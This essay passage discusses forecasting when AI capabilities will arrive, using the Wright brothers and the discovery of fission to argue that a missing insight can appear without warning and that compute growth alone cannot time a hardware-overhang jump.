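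Better questions can get more out of experts. Yudkowsky once asked a panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named something. One chose a high score on a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, and within months researchers had made unexpected progress on it. Asking what a technology still lacks may be even more useful. Wilbur Wright could answer that question about powered flight in 1901, even though he had no idea when it would arrive.

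### When the missing piece is an insight

People can measure an input such as engine power as it gets closer to the required level every year, but an insight may show no progress until somebody has it. Clancy considers 10% a year a plausible chance of rediscovering an important idea. If a discovery has that chance, the average remaining wait is ten years, however long people have already waited. Yudkowsky describes this situation, in which the future looks equally distant until it arrives. A well-informed forecaster would still say "about ten years" on the day before the discovery.

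The discovery of fission came with little warning. No measured trend in the 1930s was leading up to it, and nobody could have predicted it from the power of ordinary explosives. Szilard had thought about chain reactions for five years, but in December 1938, just as Hahn and Strassmann were finding barium in their uranium, he wrote to the British Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw his patent. Once physicists knew about fission, the remaining work on a bomb was mostly producing enough material, and insiders could follow that quite closely.

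Some insights come with warning. The Wrights' gliders improved from year to year, and neural networks read digits long before they could recognize photographs. Greenblatt expects similar warning of a new AI method, while Byrnes's view implies that only a few researchers would see it coming.

In the original hardware-overhang argument, therefore, people can't use compute, the most obvious indicator, to predict when the jump will happen. Compute can pass the necessary level without anyone noticing, and its later growth doesn't indicate when the missing idea will come. Tracking compute is still worthwhile because it shows how much surplus would be available when the idea does come. To predict the date, people would have to watch for small experiments that do surprisingly well for their size, and ask the researchers closest to the problem what they still can't do.
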